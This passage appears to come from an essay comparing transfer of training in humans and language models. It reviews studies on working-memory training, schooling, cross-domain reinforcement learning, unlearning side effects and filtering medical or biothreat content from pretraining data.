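Overlap also predicts that transfer should shrink gradually as tasks have less in common. Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, combined 41 studies of 2,375 children and found that near-transfer effects were proportional to the similarity between the trained task and the test. A single memory factor could also produce this gradient, but only if the more similar tests happened to load more heavily on it.

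However, researchers in this area judge similarity by content, and Jensen's examples showed that the content of two tests predicts their correlation poorly. In a small experiment reported in *Can Training Enhance Face Cognition Abilities in Middle-Aged Adults?*, people who practised recognising faces at speed became faster on tasks with objects and on a general test of mental speed, but did no better on the other face tasks. The gains appeared in tests of speed rather than tests of faces, so someone who had classified the tests by subject would have called the successful transfer far and the failed transfer near.

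Near transfer is also less dependable than the average suggests. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a review of training for older people with mild cognitive impairment, reports an immediate near-transfer effect of 0.14 across six trials, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.50. The results varied widely between trials. We would expect some variation if subskills overlap, because programmes and tests differ in the subskills they involve, but small trials would vary even if the true effect were always the same. Sala and colleagues report that the typical study had about 20 people in each group, whereas reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175.

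Sala and colleagues combined only effects measured immediately after training. Under mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow, some benefits could appear only later. *Does working memory training in children need to be adaptive?* reports a randomised trial that retested children after six months. Children whose training had adjusted to their level scored 0.18 points below the active control group on repeating digits backwards immediately after training, and 0.22 points below it six months later. Neither difference was significant. The trial therefore offers no sign of a delayed gain, but its margins of error are wide enough that a modest one is possible.

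### Schooling and long training

A few weeks of memory practice may be too little to change a general ability. Schooling lasts for years and covers many subjects, and there is good evidence that it raises intelligence scores. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes a Norwegian reform that added two years of compulsory school at different times in different areas. Researchers used data on more than 100,000 men to estimate a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year. But IQ is a total over many tests, so it can rise because g has risen or because several separate skills have improved.

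Ritchie and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations using data from 1,091 Scottish people. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and all took ten tests in a follow-up at about 70. The researchers compared three statistical models, all accounting for intelligence at 11. In one, schooling affected the later scores only through g. Another added direct effects on two of the tests. In the model that fitted best, schooling had no effect on g but directly affected seven of the ten tests, with the largest effect on a memory test. It had no clear direct effect on the other three, which included repeating digits backwards.

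This is evidence against the idea that schooling works only by raising g, but it isn't strong evidence for bonds. The direct effects were small, all three models fitted well, and people who stay at school longer may differ in ways that a test at age 11 doesn't capture. The result is also consistent with Spearman's view that education mostly changes specific abilities and normally has little if any effect on g. In Thomson's terms, school would have strengthened many bonds, but not an even sample of the whole pool.

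Average scores have also risen from one generation to the next, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *To g or Not to g?* found that, among children aged 7 to 15, the gains on eight of 11 subtests departed modestly from what each subtest's loading on general ability predicted. This was not a training experiment, so the finding shows that scores can rise unevenly but not why they rose.

The most favourable evidence for broad transfer comes from an experiment that the psychologist Radivoy Kvashchev ran in Yugoslavia in the 1970s. For three years, 149 students at one secondary school had lessons in creative problem-solving at least once a week, while 147 students at another school had ordinary lessons. In one exercise, students had to think of ways for a man with his hands and legs tied to eat a piece of bread hanging five centimetres from his mouth. One solution was to blow on the bread to make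 it swing. All the students took 28 intelligence tests before the training and three times afterwards, the last at about age 19.

Stankov and Lee (2020), in *We Can Boost IQ*, reanalysed the results and concluded that the trained students had gained about 10 IQ points more than the others. An earlier analysis had given about seven. The estimates differ because they use different standard deviations. The earlier one used the spread of scores at the beginning of the experiment, which was larger than at the end. Using only the final spread would give 14 points. Some of the narrowing may have occurred because able students were approaching the maximum score, in which case dividing by a smaller spread exaggerates the gain. The estimate of seven is therefore safer.

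Even seven points, about half a standard deviation, is far more than we would expect from the other studies of far transfer. But each kind of lesson took place in only one school, so anything else that differed between the schools could have produced the result. The control group also had higher scores at the start, which gave the trained group more room to improve.

The trained students gained more on 27 of the 28 tests. If the training caused these gains, their breadth fits a rise in g better than a change in a few private bonds. But the advantage ranged from almost nothing in arithmetic to 19 points in classifying words. With about 150 students in each group, chance would typically shift the figure for one test by only about two points, if we ignore differences between the schools. If g alone explained this range, the arithmetic test's loading on g would have to be close to zero, which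 is implausible for a test of intelligence. The pattern is easier to explain if the lessons strengthened many subskills that most of the tests used to different degrees, or if they raised both g and some specific abilities.

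## What happens to other abilities when one is trained or removed?

Kvashchev's results could have come from any difference between his two schools. Language model researchers avoid this problem by copying one model, training each copy on a different subject and comparing it with the original. Most recent experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it solves a problem correctly.

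### Which domains gain from training on others?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained each copy on 3,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, or simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They then tested every copy on all six domains.

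Mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from another domain, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly with training on their own problems. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains helped more on easier tests than on harder ones. A model with 32 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. A copy trained on all 18,000 problems did about as well in each domain as a copy trained only on that domain, and sometimes better, so the domains interfered with each other very little.

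Overlap could explain this if logic puzzles rely mainly on subskills that other domains don't use, because only training on logic puzzles would then strengthen those subskills. But a single general ability, g, would explain it just as well if mathematics, code and science had the highest loadings on g. The results would count against g only if the ranking of the untrained tasks depended on what the model was trained on, or if some of their scores fell.

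The design may also have hidden some losses. From each training run, Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept the version with the best average score across all the tests, which favours versions that retained their other abilities. In a separate experiment, they trained the model mostly on hard mathematics problems instead of a full mixture. It scored higher on AMC, a mathematics competition (58.4% versus 52.1%), but lower on HumanEval, a programming test (73.1% versus 82.3%). Transfer therefore depends on which problems a developer chooses within a subject, as well as on the subject.

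### Mathematics, code and knowledge

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used more training data and a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-based reasoning, using 40,000 problems for each, and tested all three on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven of these benchmarks.

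| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
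| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Mathematics training raised scores on six of the seven programming benchmarks. Code training raised two of the four mathematics scores and lowered the other two. Neither helped with knowledge tasks on average, but knowledge training helped with mathematics. Such asymmetry fits the overlap model, in which the transfer share from one task to another depends on how much the first task uses the second's subskills. Mathematics would transfer well to code, and code less well to mathematics, if mathematics used most of the subskills that code needs along with many others.

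Other results fit less well. Knowledge training lowered the average score on knowledge benchmarks, although the model's rewards rose by 71% during training. The model evidently learned something about the training problems that the benchmarks did not measure. The transfer share is not meaningful here because the gain on the trained domain is negative. The domain averages also hide differences between tests. All three kinds of training raised scores on PubMedQA but lowered them on FinBench and on MedQA, another medical test.

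Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the models they were made from. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained on average 11.08 percentage points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on knowledge tasks. The knowledge average combines large changes in both directions. On TabFact, which asks whether a statement about a table is true or false, one model fell from 64.2% to 7.1% and another rose from 4.3% to 64.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the two low scores probably mean that the models did not give usable answers. The average is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the models gained or lost.

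Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, found a similar asymmetry in a narrower skill. They trained a small model to pick the correct solution from a list, using either mathematics or programming problems. The gains below are in percentage points over the same model before training.

| Training | Average gain on three mathematics tests | Gain on a programming test |
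|---|---|---|
| Choosing mathematics solutions | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| Choosing programs | 4.7 | 2.1 |

The transfer share is 1.7/13.9, or 0.12, from mathematics to code, and 4.7/2.1, or 2.2, from code to mathematics. The second share is much larger only because the programming score barely changed under either kind of training, so the difference doesn't show that code is the better training. If we instead compare each gain with the gain from direct training, mathematics training achieved about 82% of the direct gain on code, and code training achieved 34% of the direct gain on mathematics.

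In the simple additive model, where training raises every subskill of a task equally, both calculations give the same answer. They disagree here because the training strengthened subskills unevenly, or because a point on one test represents more skill than a point on the other. The second calculation is the more plausible estimate of overlap, and it implies that selecting mathematics solutions uses about 2.4 times as many subskills as selecting programs. That estimate is very rough because the gains on the programming test were only two points.

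### Mathematics training that helps puzzles and hurts code

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, started with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The base version had only been pretrained, and the instruct version had also been trained to follow instructions. They trained some copies on a broad collection of mathematics problems and others on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The table gives percentage scores on two programming tests and two kinds of logic puzzle.

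| Version and training | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before training | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, broad mathematics | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base, CountDown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Instruct, before training | 82.9 | 62.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruct, broad mathematics | 78.1 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| Instruct, CountDown | 79.9 | 61.2 | 24.3 | 29.4 |

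Mathematics training raised the average puzzle score in every case and lowered the average programming score. Training the base version on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie, raised its score on the MATH500 mathematics test from 56.4% to 68.4%. Shared subskills for step-by-step deduction would explain why mathematics and puzzle training each improved the other skill. A rise in g could not explain the programming losses, because it would raise every score.

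After broad mathematics training, the base version gained 12 points on HumanEval but lost 26 on MBPP, which is odd because both tests involve writing short programs. Li and colleagues included three worked examples with each MBPP problem and none with HumanEval. The training may have changed how the model responded to the examples without making it worse at programming.

Code training lowered the base version's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 50.8% but raised the instruct version's from 69.0% to 72.0%. Scores on the knights-and-knaves puzzles changed in the same directions. Li and colleagues attribute the base version's lower scores to the rigid structure of the code data, which they say led it to write its answers to other problems in inconsistent formats that their software could not read.

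### The same training in two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models from different companies, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics overall, but many other scores rose in one model and fell in the other.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
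|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

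Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, eight rose in one model and fell in the other. Some of these differences are small. The tool-use scores are all multiples of 1/97, so the test probably had 97 questions, and each model's score changed by only eight or nine answers. The differences in planning and common sense are harder to dismiss. For MC-TACO, the evaluators compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, so it didn't have to write an answer in a particular format.

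Mathematics training did not move planning in the same direction in both models, which suggests that overlap doesn't depend only on the tasks. The models may have learned to plan in different ways, with one model's planning sharing more with how it does mathematics. If so, a map of shared subskills made for one model might need to be redrawn for another.

The comparison is confounded because Gemma had been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Li and colleagues' code experiment suggests that this difference alone can reverse an effect, even between versions with the same pretraining. Gemma also gained only 2 points on MATH500, while Qwen gained 12, so the training may have changed Gemma less. A cleaner test would use two instruction-tuned models that start with similar scores.

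### Coding practice and outside coding tests

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (October 2026), Mehta, Ritchie and Chen studied transfer between more similar tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 expert-built tasks from Surge AI, their employer. In 1,000 tasks, the model had to change an existing software project, and in the other 700 it had to produce something by typing commands. They tested it on six benchmarks and found no overlap between the training tasks and the test tasks.

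| Benchmark | Tasks | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

All six scores rose, although the largest gain was only four more tasks out of 20. Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training and concluded that it had mostly learned to finish a job. It became better at meeting every requirement, testing its work thoroughly and leaving existing features intact. Before training, half of its failed attempts on DeepSWE had passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature.

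Conjunctive scoring helps explain how such a change can produce large gains. If a task has 20 independent requirements and the model meets each one 95% of the time, it completes the task 36% of the time. If it meets each one 98% of the time, it completes the task 67% of the time.

These results are consistent with shared subskills, but they cover only a narrow range of abilities. Terminal-Bench 3 includes tasks in science, security and media, but all six benchmarks involve working with software. Mehta and colleagues did not test whether the model got worse at history or French. They cite earlier work by their group in which practice on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. That supports the idea that some working habits carry over between subjects.

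### Why would training lower other scores?

In the models behind the transfer-share formula, strengthening a subskill never lowers a score. To explain a lower score after training, these models need another assumption. They could include J. R. Thompson's interference factors, which help on one test and hinder on another, or they could assume that training weakens the subskills it does not use. Before adding either, we should check whether the language model has lost an ability.

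Output format explains some of the apparent losses. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained both models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Afterwards, Qwen's score on a test called Science fell from 42.2% to exactly zero, while its score on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 42.4% to 56.1%. Qwen probably stopped answering the first test in the expected form, since it is unlikely to have lost all its science while improving at graduate science.

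Formatting can produce false gains too. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it that much about reading. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tried to guard against such effects by training until scores levelled off, using the same instructions in every run, and repeating the experiment with a larger model that followed instructions better. These precautions make it less likely that formatting explains their results, but cannot rule it out.

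Forgetting probably explains some of the remaining losses. Training changes parameters that other tasks also use, and training on mathematics problems doesn't penalize a model for losing its French. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma's score for following instructions fell from 69.3% to 23.9%, and its score on LiveCodeBench from 30.5% to 8.9%. It lost only 5 and 9 points on the two tests that used answer probabilities instead of written answers. The tests differ in other ways, but this suggests that Gemma had forgotten something and that formatting made the loss look larger on the written tests.

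Training can also draw out an ability that a model already has. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem in MATH500. Before training, it solved 73% of the problems on a typical single attempt and 97.8% at least once. After mathematics training, it solved 87% on a typical attempt and 96.6% at least once. Training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Training in one domain could also draw out an existing ability in another by encouraging a habit that helps with both, such as working step by step.

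This explanation fits Cheng, Hao and colleagues' finding that training on other subjects mostly helped mathematics, code and science, which they believe were common in the model's pretraining data. It fits less well with the result on BoxNet, a reasoning task that Qwen rarely solved. Mathematics training raised the share of BoxNet problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, though Qwen may already have been able to solve the additional problems on very rare occasions.

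### Shared strategies can cause losses

Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a theory that could explain both gains and losses without any subskill becoming weaker. They suppose that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to choose strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference spreads to other problems that the model represents similarly.

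In their simplified model, training eventually leaves only the set S of strategies with the most support from related training problems. The model keeps using these in the same proportions as before. If M is the set of strategies that work on a new problem, the chance of choosing one of them after training is

P(S and M) / P(S)

where P is the probability, before training, of choosing a strategy in the given set. For example, suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts, exhaustive search on 30% and trial and error on 20%. Mathematics training keeps algebra and search, but eliminates trial and error.

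| Strategies that work on the new problem | Chance before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 30% | 38% |
| Search or trial and error | 50% | 38% |
| Trial and error | 20% | 0% |

The similarity between two tasks therefore determines how far a preference for a strategy spreads from one to the other. To predict whether it will help, a developer would also need to know which strategies each task requires and which ones the model already favours. Differences in existing preferences could explain why identical training helped planning in one model and hurt it in another.

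Some direct evidence supports the theory. Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics training, and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question, but a sample of 16 would miss many rare strategies. The researchers analysed strategies only in Qwen, so they did not test whether different preferences caused the opposite results in Gemma.

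### Unlearning facts

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a trained model by unlearning, which is further training designed to make it forget. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage spreads to other knowledge. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 sets of 50 passages each for models to forget. After unlearning each set, they tested the model on the target passages, other passages about the same topic, and passages about the other nine topics.

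They measured the damage mainly by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They also used multiple-choice questions about the passages, but only for Llama 3.1 8B with gradient ascent.

| Passages | Increase in perplexity | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
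| Other topics | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage decreased with distance, as overlap predicts. But correct answers fell almost as much for other topics (2.9 points, before rounding) as for the same topic (3.6 points). If the damage came mainly from shared subskills, the drop should have been much smaller for other topics, so much of the damage was probably general. Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the target text badly and includes nothing to protect other text. The removal was also far from complete, since the model still answered more than half of the questions about the target passages.

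Two gentler methods followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, but they also affected the target less. They raised its perplexity by at most 1.65 times, compared with as much as 12.85 times for gradient ascent on a second model. A developer comparing methods by their side effects should therefore also check how much of the target each one removed.

A good average score on ordinary benchmarks can hide serious damage of this kind. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a search for questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not after. Unlearned models gave extremely poor answers to 75.2% of the test questions about knowledge close to the target. Because the researchers were looking for failures, we would not expect this rate in everyday use.

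### Withholding a topic from pretraining

A developer can also prevent a model from learning a topic in the first place. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the pretraining text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge that is closely related to useful subjects, as medicine is to biology.

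Document filtering discards whole documents about medicine from the training data, while token filtering removes only the medical words and phrases and keeps the rest of the text. Token filtering did less harm to biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. Some of the side effects of document filtering therefore come from losing useful non-medical text in the discarded documents, not from subskills that medicine and biology share.

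The largest models trained on filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. We would expect this pattern if the filter mostly removed subskills private to medicine and a few that biology also needs. Rathi and Radford estimate that the strongest filter left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

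They also measured how easily the knowledge returned. They retrained the filtered models on medical text, along with a model that had undergone RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to the unwanted subject. At the largest size, the model with the strongest filter needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered model. Unlearning had apparently left much of the medical knowledge in place, so a little training could make it usable again, while the filtered model had to learn it for the first time.

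In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with larger models and a more realistic target. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents about biology with possible military uses. The models showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps.

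However, the filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. To answer a question, a model needs both relevant facts and general procedures, such as reading a passage and drawing conclusions from it. The models had learned these procedures from other text, so filtering did not remove them. This is good for the models' other abilities, but it means a search engine could supply much of what the filter removed.

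A general procedure would be much harder to remove in this way. A developer can delete most of the pages about a particular disease, but nearly every kind of text contains examples of drawing a conclusion from evidence. All four removal studies targeted knowledge, so they offer little evidence about the effects of trying to remove a skill such as long-term planning. The overlap model predicts much wider damage in that case, because many tasks would share the skill's subskills.

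### Has anyone predicted transfer from overlap?

A direct test of the overlap model would identify the subskills that several tasks share, use them to predict the effects of training on each task, and then carry out the training. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done all three, though several have done part of the test.

The closest study is *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026). It found the 400 most important components for each task using attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to the model's answers. It then compared how much two tasks' components overlapped with how fine-tuning on one task affected the other. In all three models tested, more overlap went with a larger loss on the other task.

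The simple overlap model instead predicts that training one task should help another more if they share more components. The result makes sense if training adjusts the shared components to suit one task at the other's expense. The researchers froze the shared components and trained only the rest of the model, which is close to training only private subskills. This recovered part of the lost performance, so changes to the shared components caused at least some of the damage.

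The finding may not apply to all tasks. The researchers chose tasks they considered dissimilar and compared each with only four others. Related tasks might benefit from the same adjustment. Tasks can also share a component without sharing a subskill, because one part of a network can contribute to several unrelated abilities. We would need to know what the component does for each task before predicting whether changing it would help or hurt.

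Other studies have measured overlap without testing transfer. *Less is MoE* (2026) identified the parts of a model worth keeping for each of eight benchmarks. Two programming tests had 66.5% of these parts in common, two mathematics tests had 65.3%, and a mathematics test and a programming test had 59.3%. The method kept the same number of parts for every benchmark, so the parts two benchmarks share are the same percentage of each one's total. This measure therefore could not predict that training would transfer better in one direction than the other. Kim and colleagues' Benchmark Profiling can show such asymmetries because it disables the parts behind one ability and measures the harm to each benchmark, but it did not include training.

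Hu and colleagues compared a model's reasoning across domains by sorting its solution steps into types such as planning and checking. On a scale where zero means an identical mix of steps, mathematics and code differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge by 0.29, and code and knowledge by 0.69. The most similar pair also showed clear transfer, at least from mathematics to code. But the measure gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot explain why knowledge training helped mathematics while mathematics training did not help knowledge. They used the measure to interpret their results and did not make predictions from it.

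Su and colleagues predicted the side effects of unlearning without using subskills. They trained a statistical model whose only inputs were features of the texts, such as similarity of meaning, vocabulary and length. It predicted the damage to each set of passages as a fraction of the damage to the target, which is the removal equivalent of a transfer share. For Llama 3.1 8B with gradient ascent, the best version explained 82% of the variance on topics it had not seen in training. On a final topic set aside from the start, the best version explained 71%.

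Developers may therefore be able to predict some side effects without knowing what the subskills are. But Su and colleagues tested this only on knowledge from encyclopaedia articles, where similar texts are likely to contain related facts. Text similarity may be a poor guide to shared procedures. Mathematics problems and logic puzzles can have few words in common, yet in Li and colleagues' experiments, training on either type improved performance on the other.

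*Donors and Recipients* (2025) could help organise a test for procedures. It fine-tunes a model on one combination of task and language at a time and gives each task two scores. The donor score is the average change in other tasks after training on that task, and the recipient score is the average change in that task after training on others. If tasks drew their subskills at random and training strengthened all of a task's subskills equally, a task's donor score would be proportional to its richness. Researchers could estimate richness first, for example by disabling parts of the model, and then check whether the richest tasks were the best donors.
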